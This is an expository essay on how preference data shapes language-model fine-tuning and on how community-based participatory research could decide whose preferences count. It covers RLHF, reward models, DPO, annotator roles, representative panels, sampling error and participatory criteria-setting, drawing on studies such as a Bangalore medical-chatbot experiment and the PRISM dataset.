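# Community participation in choosing whose preferences shape model fine-tuning

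## How preference data shapes a model, and what participatory research is

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent but also liable to reproduce whatever the text contained, including insults and bad advice. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data to change how it behaves. Part of that set is preference data, which records which of two or more responses a person judged better. The people who make these judgments are called annotators, and someone has to choose them. Community-based participatory research (CBPR) is an approach, best established in public health, in which the people a study concerns share in running it. Applying CBPR to fine-tuning would mean letting a community decide, through research it helps run, what a model that serves it should learn.

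*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) reports a Bangalore study in which 100 people on a large institutional campus compared pairs of chatbot transcripts about a cold, a small child's viral diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots reached the same correct diagnosis, but one recommended the treatment in clinical guidelines, which for the cold was rest, fluids and steam. The other recommended what local doctors commonly prescribe: antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal for the child and an injection for the headache. Fifty-four of the 100 chose the locally usual treatment in at least two of the three cases, which is too close to an even split to be statistically significant. One participant objected to the advice to rest, saying, "We can take rest by ourselves." Preferences differed much more by education.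 The locally usual treatment was preferred by 72% of people whose schooling had ended by grade 12, against 36% of those with degrees.

The researchers then showed another 100 people the same guideline treatments, each with a one-sentence explanation in front, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. This time 85 preferred the guideline version, so a good part of the preference for antibiotics depended on whether the alternative came with an explanation. The researchers didn't train a model on any of these choices, and they compared them with clinical guidelines, not with the choices of a developer's annotators. But a developer building a chatbot for that campus would have to decide whose choices to train on, and that decision would change which treatments the chatbot recommends.

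In other disagreements it is easier to take a side, because local people know things that a distant annotator doesn't. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) reports that a menstrual-health chatbot suggested lying under a tree to a woman who asked about pain, in a place where women have no private outdoor space and norms of modesty rule it out. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) cites a survey of 109 physicians on how they tell a patient about leukaemia. Those in the United States more often disclosed the diagnosis directly, while those in India, Argentina and Brazil more often disclosed it in stages or spoke to a family member first.

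### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps: annotators rank responses, the developer combines the rankings, a reward model learns to predict them, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

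The candidate responses that annotators choose between usually come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models differ in how they phrase things, and that comparisons drawn from a closely related model make the later training more robust. This is inconvenient for a community, because judgments collected on one model's answers are probably less useful for training a different model.

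The annotator then sees a prompt with two responses and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale with no midpoint so that annotators could not declare a tie, but the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. The preferred response may still be a poor answer, because annotators only judge it against the alternatives shown. Annotators also tend to favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting and agreement with their own views, and a model can learn these preferences.

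Collecting this data is expensive, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. Deliveries typically run for six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had published its full human preference data along with the methods used to collect it, so outsiders can rarely check whose preferences a model reflects.

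The next step is aggregation, in which a rule combines many people's judgments into one training signal. Coyne distinguishes a binary signal, such as the majority's choice, from a scalar one, such as the percentage who chose each response. If 54 people prefer one of the antibiotics chatbot's responses and 46 prefer the other, majority rule treats the first as the outright winner, while the percentages preserve how close the vote was.

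The reward model turns these comparisons into scores. Its usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that one item beats another:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give A a one-half probability of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Only the gap between the scores affects the probability, so a score means nothing by itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula by assuming that every item has some hidden positive strength p, which people's choices reflect noisily. The chance that A wins is its share of the combined strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r) and dividing through gives the formula above. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable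 as possible.

Applying the formula to the Bangalore numbers gives only an illustration, because they count people, not single choices. With two responses, the best-fitting gap is the one at which the formula returns the observed share. For the whole group, that gap is ln(54/46), or 0.16, in favour of the antibiotics chatbot. For the people with less schooling it is 0.94 in the same direction, and for the graduates it is 0.58 in the opposite direction. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the response can learn only one gap, which will be near 0.16 and match neither group.

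In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. If the optimization is strong enough, the model can consistently produce a kind of response that only a slim majority of annotators preferred.

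Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons but skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It divides the probability the language model gives a response by the probability given by a frozen copy from before the training, and uses that ratio as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one until the formula fits the annotators' choices. DPO is simpler and cheaper to run, which matters to a small project. But it doesn't change whose comparisons are used, and pooling them hides a split between two groups just as much as it does with a reward model.

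### Examples, written principles and AI judges

People can also shape a model without comparing answers. The oldest method is to have them write the answers the model should give, then train the model to imitate those answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method others followed, was trained first on human demonstrations like these and then on comparisons.

Another way is to write down principles and have an AI apply them. Anthropic introduced this as Constitutional AI in 2022, and Lambert describes its two stages in *Lecture 7* of a course based on the book. In the first stage, the model drafts a response, checks it against a principle from a written list (the "constitution"), revises it, and repeats this with further principles. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the final versions. In the second, an AI judge receives a prompt, two responses and some of the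 principles, and picks the response that fits the principles better. Those picks replace the human comparisons, and the rest of RLHF is unchanged. Human judgment enters through the wording of the principles, so whose judgment counts depends on who writes them.

A more recent, related method uses rubrics. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, with some items that a response must satisfy and others that count in its favour. An AI judge scores responses against it.

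Lambert judges that AI-written text has largely replaced human-written text as the source of example answers at leading developers, because at scale it is better than what most human writers produce. The choice between human and AI sources is less settled for preference data. A human comparison costs somewhere between one dollar and more than ten, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent, and academic studies find that the two perform comparably. Yet the leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage worth guarding. The exact mix of human and AI data in the latest models is not public.

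Anthropic's documents are consistent with that description. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude uses the company's constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published the same year, describes fine-tuning aimed at the constitution's values and crowd workers who help through "preference selection". Anthropic (2026) repeated both statements in June for Claude Fable 5. Neither card gives the proportions of preference data that come from Claude and from crowd workers.

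The training process around the comparisons has also become more complex. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace it from InstructGPT's three stages to Llama 3 in 2024, which went through six rounds of reward-model filtering, imitation and DPO. In 2025, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, became central. In 2026, several developers train specialist models and merge them into one. A community's comparisons would be one of many inputs to such a process, and later stages could weaken their effect.

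Written principles therefore look attractive to a community with little money, since a few people could draft a page of them and an AI judge could apply it to a million responses. But there is some evidence that AI judges' ratings can differ a lot from people's, even when both use the same criteria. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) drew up criteria for health answers from interviews with five Indian civil-society organisations. Native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then rated three models' answers by those criteria, and so did two AI judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M. The AI judges' scores correlated with each other at about 0.40, but with the human ratings at only about 0.13. On helpfulness, Sarvam-M's scores were almost unrelated to the human ratings.

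That comparison needs some care because the AI judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, which leaves little variation to correlate with the human ratings. Noise in the human ratings would also lower the correlation, and both judges are much less capable than current models. Still, the people and the AI judges reached different verdicts using the same criteria, so a community that supplies its principles can't assume that an AI judge will apply them as its members would.

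### Sharing control of research

Israel, Parker and colleagues (2005), in *Community-Based Participatory Research*, define CBPR in public health as a partnership in which community members, representatives of organisations and researchers take part equitably in every aspect of the research, and share both the decisions and the responsibility. Its roots usually go back, in historians' accounts, to the psychologist Kurt Lewin's "action research" in the 1940s and to the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire's work with poor adults. Israel and colleagues list nine principles:

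- The community is a "unit of identity", a group whose members identify with one another.
- The work builds on strengths and resources the community already has.
- The partnership is equitable in all phases, and shares power with an eye to social inequality.
- All partners learn from one another and gain skills.
- Producing knowledge and acting on it stay in balance, to everyone's benefit.
- The research addresses health problems that matter locally, and their many causes.
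- Work proceeds in repeated cycles.
- Results go to all partners, who also help to spread them.
- The commitment is long-term.

They present these as an ideal that partnerships approach gradually, and expect each partnership to decide on its own version. The six American children's health centres they describe vary widely. In Detroit, a steering committee that included seven community organisations helped define the research questions, design the surveys, hire key staff and interpret the findings. In California's Salinas Valley, the partners' overall role was to advise the researchers. A community also need not be a neighbourhood. The New Jersey centre worked with families of autistic children across four states.

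If fine-tuning followed the Detroit arrangement, community partners would have a say over the prompts, the candidate responses, the choice of annotators, the aggregation rule and the later uses of the data. Ordinary annotators have no say over any of these. This is an inference, since none of these centres dealt with language models. CBPR practices such as "member checking" would also transfer. *How is who* (Caniglia and Russo, 2024) mentions this practice, in which researchers take their interpretation back to the participants and ask whether it is right. The equivalent would be to show people the responses that a reward model trained on their choices scores highest and ask whether that is what they meant, and many graduates in Bangalore would presumably have said no.

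Participation has a more mixed history than CBPR's principles suggest. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace participatory approaches mostly to Scandinavian researchers of the 1970s and 1980s, who wanted workers to have more control over their workplaces. In the same decades, large American companies took up participatory design to make better office technology at lower cost, which did not require that the workers who helped benefit from it. Earlier, British colonial administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs and claimed that this made their rule legitimate.

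The standard tool for telling such cases apart is the ladder of participation, which Sherry Arnstein published in 1969 after working on American urban programmes. The bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, only look like participation. Next come informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people hear about a decision, give their opinion or get a few seats on a committee while somebody else decides. Real power starts at partnership and rises through delegated power to citizen control. Birhane and colleagues quote Arnstein's description of participation without a redistribution of power as "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". They also discuss the newer term participation-washing, which refers to a process that its organisers present as participatory although participants could not change its outcome.

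Annotation on a commercial platform is consultation at best, because the developer collects the annotator's opinion but makes every decision about how to use it. CBPR aims at partnership, in which decisions are shared. Grassroots work in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, often aims higher than partnership. Speakers organise the work on their own languages themselves, as in Masakhane, a network for African languages. The researchers and the community can therefore be the same people, whereas CBPR typically joins outside researchers to a community partner.

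### Legitimate data and usable data

It helps to judge the legitimacy of preference data separately from its usability, because a higher rung of participation doesn't by itself produce data that can train a model. Preference data is legitimate if its contributors had the standing to decide and took part under fair terms. It is usable if it is reliable, varied and plentiful enough to change a model in the intended direction.

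Laboratories pay millions of dollars for commercial comparison data because it improves their models, but useful data can still lack a legitimate claim to decide how a model behaves. Coyne, who separates three roles an annotator might play, finds it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority over a model's behaviour merely by holding the job. Coyne thinks authority would also require that annotators be chosen randomly or representatively and that the developer agree to be bound by their judgments, conditions that good pay and clear instructions do not meet.

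The civil-society organisations that Hamna and colleagues interviewed are close to the reverse case. They worked closely with the communities concerned, four of the five had already deployed chatbots, and each named its own representative. They were willing to help but could spare only a few sessions of about an hour, and had no capacity to write sample answers or apply detailed criteria to models' output. They were not paid, which counts against the terms on which they took part. The researchers sorted the interview material into query themes and rating criteria. This is valuable guidance, but a reward model cannot learn from it directly, whether or not the organisations are paid. The project paid native speakers to make the comparisons, and they judged three pairs of answers to each of 810 questions. Those 2,430 pairs have the right form for training, but the project used them only to evaluate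 models.

Data can also pass both tests and still train a model to give false information. Suppose a well-run partnership in Bangalore collected thousands of comparisons on fair terms, and the resulting chatbot recommended antibiotics for colds. The advice would be wrong, and some of the harm from resistant bacteria would fall on people who had no say in it. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and deciding what role annotators should have in each. For a clinic's chatbot, that could mean leaving the choice of drug to clinicians and asking the community how to explain it and which family members should hear a diagnosis first.

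## Who counts as the community, and who speaks for it

To ask a community how a chatbot should explain a treatment, a developer needs to find somebody who can answer for the community. To learn what people on the Bangalore campus think, the developer could survey a random sample of them, work with a local health organisation, or collect posts from an online group for Bangalore residents. These methods reach different people and would probably give different answers. How much that matters depends on how the developer plans to use the answers.

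### What an annotator is there to do

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely. In the evidence role, annotators know something the designers don't, so ignoring them would be irrational. Their evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or a community's views, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. In the authority role, annotators have the standing to decide because of who they are, so their judgments give the designers a reason to change the model even when the designers think those judgments are wrong.

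Each role calls for a different way of running the project:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' answers or with one another | Majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare annotators with one another | Majority is usually enough |
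| Evidence about preferences | A representative pool, or people who know the community well | Would most people here find this offensive? | Neither comparison is suitable | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the model be able to produce this? | Neither comparison is suitable | Open to argument, with majority rule as the default |

A community project could probably go wrong most easily when checking annotators' work. Dropping annotators who deviate makes sense if they are there to copy the designers, but if they are there to represent a divided population, their disagreement is part of the information, and dropping the outliers removes the minority. OpenAI's researchers wrote that with InstructGPT they were "aligning to our preferences", and they favoured annotator applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In a paper from the same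 year, Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as evidence.

How a developer should use the Bangalore choices depends on which role they play. They are nearly worthless as evidence about whether antibiotics cure colds, and a developer should ask clinicians instead. They are useful as evidence about what people on the campus like, and for that purpose the developer should preserve the 54–46 split. If those 100 people had authority over the chatbot, 54 votes might settle what it recommends.

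Coyne argues that a project can't coherently combine authority with extension, because choosing people for their agreement with the designers destroys the independence that authority depends on. A developer who advertises community authority but keeps control also shifts some of the apparent blame for bad outputs onto the community. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", and it closely resembles participation-washing.

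Coyne would use authority mainly for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and which no independent standard settles, such as political controversies. Coyne would mostly leave style to the company because it owns the product. That seems right for a general-purpose assistant that people can swap for another, but it is less convincing for a chatbot at a clinic whose patients have no alternative.

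### What could give a community authority

Coyne's two conditions for authority are representative selection and a developer who agrees to be bound. Partners in community-based participatory research (CBPR) rarely meet the first. Health partnerships usually work through a community advisory board, a small group of local people who guide the research, and hardly any of these boards are statistical samples.

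Researchers often choose who represents the community. *Setting a research agenda to improve community health* describes how researchers in northern Uganda asked around at community events and then picked three people: a head teacher, the leader of a women's organisation and a well-connected representative of a non-governmental organisation. *Refining Black men’s depression measurement using participatory approaches* describes another board of three, whom research staff recruited by convenience from earlier studies. In other projects, a trusted intermediary chooses. *Using ethnographic approaches to document, evaluate, and facilitate virtual community-engaged implementation research* reports that a non-profit with 25 years of local work recruited 33 people from 17 community groups for two San Diego boards on COVID-19 testing and vaccination. In a project at the Tucson Indian Center, however,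 the elders on the 19-member board selected themselves without any screening, according to *Flexible Roles for American Indian Elders in Community-Based Participatory Research*.

Boards like these can differ a lot from the people they speak for. The six community members who advise *The Canadian multi‐ethnic research on aging (CAMERA) study* average 19 years of education. Preferences in Bangalore differed by education, so a board like that would have misrepresented the campus.

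This doesn't rule out authority for CBPR partners. Coyne relies on representativeness because annotators have no other claim to authority, since nobody elected them and only the designers agreed to it. A community organisation may have another claim, because its members may have elected its leaders or asked it to negotiate for them. CBPR can also make the developer's consent firmer, since the partners can write it into an agreement. If speakers of a language build their own model, as grassroots NLP groups might, they are the developer and need nobody else's consent.

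A broader argument for participation is that people should have a say in whatever affects them. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about how a model should behave. Designers could justify building in their own values if they could show that those values were correct. They can't, so advocates of democratic approaches try to provide a political justification instead, in which everyone affected helps to decide. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this is sufficient alone, and lean towards combining public input with expert judgment. Experts might add considerations that the public had missed, or veto some that it had put forward. Steingrüber and Baum also stress that RLHF is no more democratic than other techniques for putting values into a model, since either experts or the public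 can supply the values.

Counting everyone the model affects would include a great many people, even those who never use the chatbot but catch resistant bacteria that its advice encourages. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed people in roughly this position, who influence AI systems or are affected by them without being their main users. They conclude that such people need information before they can meaningfully consent, and need both information and consent before they have any real agency. A local partnership would struggle to meet these conditions for everyone its model might affect.

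Delegation is narrower. A community's own institutions can appoint people to speak for it, or decide directly, as when a tribal government approves a study. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) describes a municipal version in Oakland, California. After local organising against a surveillance centre, a city ordinance set up a Privacy Advisory Commission. By law, the city council must consider the commission's recommendation before it approves any new surveillance technology. But the commission had less control than the ordinance suggests, because it lacked money and its nine volunteers had no full-time staff to get information from city departments. A lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

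Self-determination goes further, because a people's right to govern itself does not come from a developer or a city. *The Right to AI* (2025) gives the example of Māori data sovereignty, which combines community-led annotation with protocols for controlling how others use Māori language data. If Māori authority over that data rests on self-determination, it does not require a company's permission or a representative sample of New Zealanders. But self-determination does not settle which Māori people or bodies should exercise that authority.

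None of these grounds makes the community's judgment correct. *Position* (2026), which argues for training AI on people's aspirations instead of their aggregate preferences, points out that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. Advocates of public input sometimes reply with Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to votes on questions with a right answer. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, it is right only about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions of independence and competence. More votes from the less-schooled participants in Bangalore would have made a wrong majority even more likely.

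### Representative panels

A developer who wants evidence about a population's preferences needs something closer to a sample of that population. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) link people's ratings of model responses to detailed profiles of those people. They recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through the online research platform Prolific. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and how they thought an AI should behave. Most then held several conversations with a selection of 21 models. Some conversations were on any topic, some on a topic that reflected the participant's values, and some on an issue that was controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

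PRISM's researchers matched participants in the United Kingdom and the United States to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they aimed for a balance between regions. All the participants spoke English, and as a group they still skewed white, Western and educated. The participants from 75 countries therefore add variety, but they don't represent what people in most of those countries think. Larger datasets, such as Community Alignment, have followed.

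Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of participants matters. They drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from each national sample, let each panel pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. In the American data, panels of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100, but their choices left non-white people worse off. Even the most popular model in the American sample came first only 45% of the time when people compared it with other models.

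The survey answers show similar divisions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what the 1,500 participants wrote about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers, and every other value in less than 25%. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views that they felt others were suppressing. People disagreed openly about other traits. Of the 15% who mentioned how human-like an AI should be, 57% wanted it to be more human-like and 33% objected. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them.

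The percentages are approximate. The answers averaged 40 words, so people wrote what came to mind, and someone who didn't mention politeness may still expect it. Two people who coded the same tenth of the answers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The conflicts are easier to trust because people state them outright in their own words.

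Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also fact-checked 50 of the conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those included at least one error. In two cases the participant had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that even in a community that asks for accuracy, members comparing answers may reward confident errors they have no way to spot.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether a more representative panel would produce a different model. They used sortition, the kind of lottery that organisers of citizens' assemblies use, and set quotas from United States population figures for seven attributes, including age, education and religion. An algorithm then set the odds of drawing each panel that met the quotas, so that the person least likely to be selected had as high a chance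 as possible. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 people.

The researchers trained small Llama models with DPO in several ways. One version used only the panel's comparisons, while another used everyone's but weighted each person by their chance of selection for the panel. In both, the researchers first averaged each person's comparisons so that people who rated more responses had no extra influence. They then judged the models against 75 principles that a separate representative panel of Americans had produced. The panel-only models consistently ranked first, and the weighted models beat those that weighted everyone equally.

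This is decent evidence that the choice of people changes what a model learns. It is weaker evidence that the panel represented Americans, since the researchers filled American quotas from PRISM's whole pool, including people in other countries. They also trained on a single draw of the lottery, so luck could explain some of the result. No one has shown the same effect for a town or a small language community, where the pool of possible annotators might be smaller than the panel.

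### What 24 people can establish

Community projects often work with a few dozen people. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error on a percentage is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of the population that holds the view. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, at p = 0.5. With 24 people it is then 20 percentage points, so a population divided exactly in half could easily give a result anywhere from 30% to 70%. With 100 people it is about 10 points, with 300 about 6, and with 3,000 about 2. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

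The margin of error is somewhat smaller in a small community, because a sample can cover a good part of it. In a community of 200, a random sample of 24 gives a margin of about 19 points, and a random sample of 100 gives about 7, compared with 10 in a large community.

Comparisons between groups need even more people. Suppose a workshop in Bangalore had 12 people with degrees and 12 with less schooling. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 37 percentage points, and the difference in the study was 36. A workshop of that size would fail to detect that difference about half the time.

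The formula covers only random sampling error, and a large sample can still be badly wrong if it reaches the wrong people. The Bangalore figures imply about equal numbers of graduates and people with less schooling. If 90% of respondents to an online survey of 3,000 people there had degrees, the survey would find about 40% support for the locally usual treatments, with a margin of error of 2 points. The figure for a balanced group was 54%. The narrow margin would make the survey look more trustworthy than a workshop, but the survey would wrongly show that most people did not support those treatments.

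A workshop of 24 people is a good way to find out which views exist in a community. If a tenth of the community holds some view, a random group of 24 has a 92% chance of including at least one person who holds it. For a view held by one in twenty, the chance is 71%. A lopsided result also indicates how common a view is. If all 24 randomly chosen people object to a response, at least 88% of the community probably would too.

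Some questions don't need a percentage. One woman who knows the area can explain that people there can't follow advice to lie under a tree, and others can confirm it. A workshop can also bring out people's reasons, which comparisons leave out. *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of data governance with three disability organisations, similarly gave up breadth for depth, and its results are "transferable rather than generalizable". Other disability groups might recognise the same concerns, but the results don't measure how common those concerns are.

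If a community has delegated a decision to 24 people, their claim to speak for the community depends on that delegation, and the developer should be able to say who made the delegation. The margin of error isn't the right test, because the 24 people are there to decide rather than to estimate what everyone else would have said.

### Partner organisations and gatekeepers

Researchers mostly find people through organisations. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined recruitment in 37 AI projects that involved outside participants. Twenty-two recruited through organisations, 17 through media, websites and online platforms, 10 through personal networks and 6 at events; some used several routes. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects and participants in only 5. People who would use the system took part in 24 projects, while people it would make decisions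 about took part in 14. Only 17 projects explained how they had recruited every group involved, so outsiders can't fully check who was speaking for whom in the other 20.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on people they already knew. One described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without finding a partner. Another had left out a relevant group because the ethics approval and logistics might have added years to the project. The interviewees came from the team's own contacts and none represented a community organisation, so the interviews don't include the community's view of these relationships. Still, the researchers' accounts suggest that who speaks for a community depends a good deal on whom a researcher knows.

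An organisation that introduces researchers to a community is a gatekeeper, because it also decides whom they don't meet, and it can end up standing in for the community. Pandey and Saxena found an example in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county said it had sought "input from the community" at meetings. Its process evaluation lists the external stakeholders as agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. In the 22 public documents that Pandey and Saxena studied, across three cities and counties, the families whom the algorithm scores never appear as participants. Parents may have attended meetings without appearing in these documents, but the county was prepared to describe input from the stakeholders it listed as input from the community.

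A clinic helping a chatbot project find participants could easily introduce its own staff and its most cooperative patients, so the developer would hear little from people who had stopped coming. *Barriers and facilitators for engaging underrepresented ethnic minority populations in healthcare research*, a review of earlier reviews, recommends telling such gatekeepers exactly whom a study wants to include and training them not to stereotype participants. That helps when gatekeepers misunderstand the task, but not when their interests conflict with the community's. A developer could work with several organisations that are independent of one another and recruit some people directly.

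The criteria for choosing representatives are open to dispute. The northern Ugandan researchers excluded politicians from their board. In *Engagement of vulnerable communities in HIV prevention research in India*, however, a woman in a focus group wanted a committee to include the ward's elected member, because that person "represents people", along with local childcare and health workers. Excluding politicians protects a project from party interests but leaves out the people with the clearest mandate. A researcher in the same Indian study asked how somebody who speaks only Hindi or a regional language could join an advisory board. PRISM also excluded such people, because it accepted only English speakers.

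### Online groups as stand-ins

Online groups are the easiest source of preference data, because their members have already written a great deal and often voted on one another's posts. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned on data from individual subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) produced responses that those communities preferred. So the data can be usable, at least for the people who post there.

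Forum posts give a developer only a weak claim to represent a community's preferences. Someone who posts in a forum for a city hasn't agreed to represent the city and may not live there. The developer usually can't tell how the forum's members differ from the rest of the community, so it can't correct for the difference by weighting their posts. The claim is far stronger when a group runs its own forum and decides to offer its posts for training, but only for a model meant for that group.

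A representative panel can show what share of a community prefers something, if the developer can reach the whole community. A partner organisation can't supply that number, but it knows which questions matter and may have a mandate to negotiate. Using both is probably sensible, with the organisation helping to set the terms and a broader sample supplying the preference comparisons. Hamna and colleagues' health project in India partly did this.

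### Disagreement and overlapping membership

Even a well-chosen representative has to speak for people who disagree with each other. Kirk and colleagues found groups of nearly identical prompts from different people, including one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked whether God exists. More generally, people's preferences differed even when the prompt was the same. A spokesperson asked for "the community's view" on such a question must either pick a side or describe the split. A developer can make it easier to report the split honestly by asking how many people would object, and who they are.

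Training makes disagreement within a community harder to handle, because a developer who deals with one board may treat its answer as unanimous. The board could record dissenting members' reasons and label each judgment as agreed or contested. Contested judgments could go to a wider sample of the community, or the model could offer both options.

People also belong to several communities at once, and quotas handle this poorly. Sana and colleagues set theirs one attribute at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of older people but hardly any older women. There are soon too few people to fill quotas for combinations of attributes. If two unrelated attributes are each found in a tenth of a population, one person in a hundred has both. A panel of 145 would contain one or two such people on average, and a random workshop of 24 would contain none about 79%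 of the time.

Coyne distinguishes between kinds of evidence. A developer needs people in proportion to their numbers to learn what a whole community prefers, but needs a wide range of people to learn how a model might hurt someone, since those in an unusual position often notice harms that others miss. A project can therefore invite more people from small overlapping groups than their share of the population would suggest, listen to all of them about harms, and weight their answers back down when it estimates what the whole community prefers.

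## Who sets the questions and the answers on offer

On the Bangalore campus, adding a sentence of explanation before each guideline treatment affected people's preferences at least as much as their education did. A developer who wanted people there to endorse the guidelines would have done better to rewrite one chatbot's lines than to survey only graduates. Surveying ten times as many people would probably have changed neither result much.

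Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a similar effect in a poll taken after the 2008 American presidential election, which asked people which issue had mattered most to their vote. Some people heard a list of five issues, while others answered in their own words. Among those who heard the list, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. In the

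 second group, 43% named something that wasn't on the list. People who heard the list could also name something else, but only 8% did, so adding an "other" box to a form won't do much to fix a bad list. Surveying more people would narrow the margins of error but wouldn't close the gap between the two groups.

Before an annotator compares two responses, somebody has decided what the conversation is about, what makes one response better than another, and which responses to show. A community could make any of these decisions without making the others.

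### Letting participants find the criteria

Developers usually set the criteria for judging responses themselves, most commonly helpfulness and harmlessness. Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, propose a process for a group to work out its own. They call the criteria "axes" because a response can have more or less of each one, such as difficulty of language. Groups that choose the same axis can still disagree about where on it the model should be. One might want simple language and another more difficult language.

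The process has four stages:

1. Familiarize. Participants learn what the model is for and practise labelling responses. The practice examples come from an unrelated subject, so that the researchers don't suggest the labels.
2. Interact. Participants talk to the model about whatever they like within its intended use.
3. Reflect. Participants go back over their own conversations, plus a few that everyone sees, and label the values they notice in the model's responses. They then refine the labels and sort them into groups. This borrows from grounded theory, a method in social science that builds categories out of the material instead of fixing them in advance.
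4. Discuss. The group meets to agree on the labels that matter most for this use, define them and attach examples. Participants rank their choices individually before and after, which lets the researchers see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

Soni and colleagues tried this with 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 15 working professionals from India. The model was meant to help high school students with history. The MIT students asked it about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, and the Indian professionals asked about ancient civilisations, colonial rule and Kashmir. Labels for the same response could differ widely. When the model described the first Thanksgiving as a harvest meal that the Pilgrims shared with the Wampanoag, some students labelled the response "factual" or "dry", and others "racially biased" or "American viewpoint".

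Both groups used the label "bias", but the Indian professionals were mostly worried about religious and colonial bias, and the students about race and how the model framed cultures. Some students wrote "bias to slavery" or "bias to natives", though people in both groups also wrote "colonial bias". If a developer had given everyone a form with a box marked "biased", one tick might have meant that the model had played down slavery, and another that its account of Indian history favoured Britain. A reward model trained on the ticks would learn some mixture of the two, and collecting more ticks wouldn't separate them. Soni and colleagues conclude that participants should define their own labels in discussion, because a researcher who sorts the labels afterwards has to guess what people meant.

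The discussions also produced criteria that an outsider might have found hard to put on a form. One participant thought the answer to an American student's question about "the first President" was obviously George Washington, but wanted an answer about who invented printing to look beyond the West. The students' final list includes an axis for how far a response should range beyond the user's own region. The Indian group wanted teachers to be able to change the school of thought behind a response so that their students could compare interpretations. Both groups wanted empathy, sources and a variable level of difficulty.

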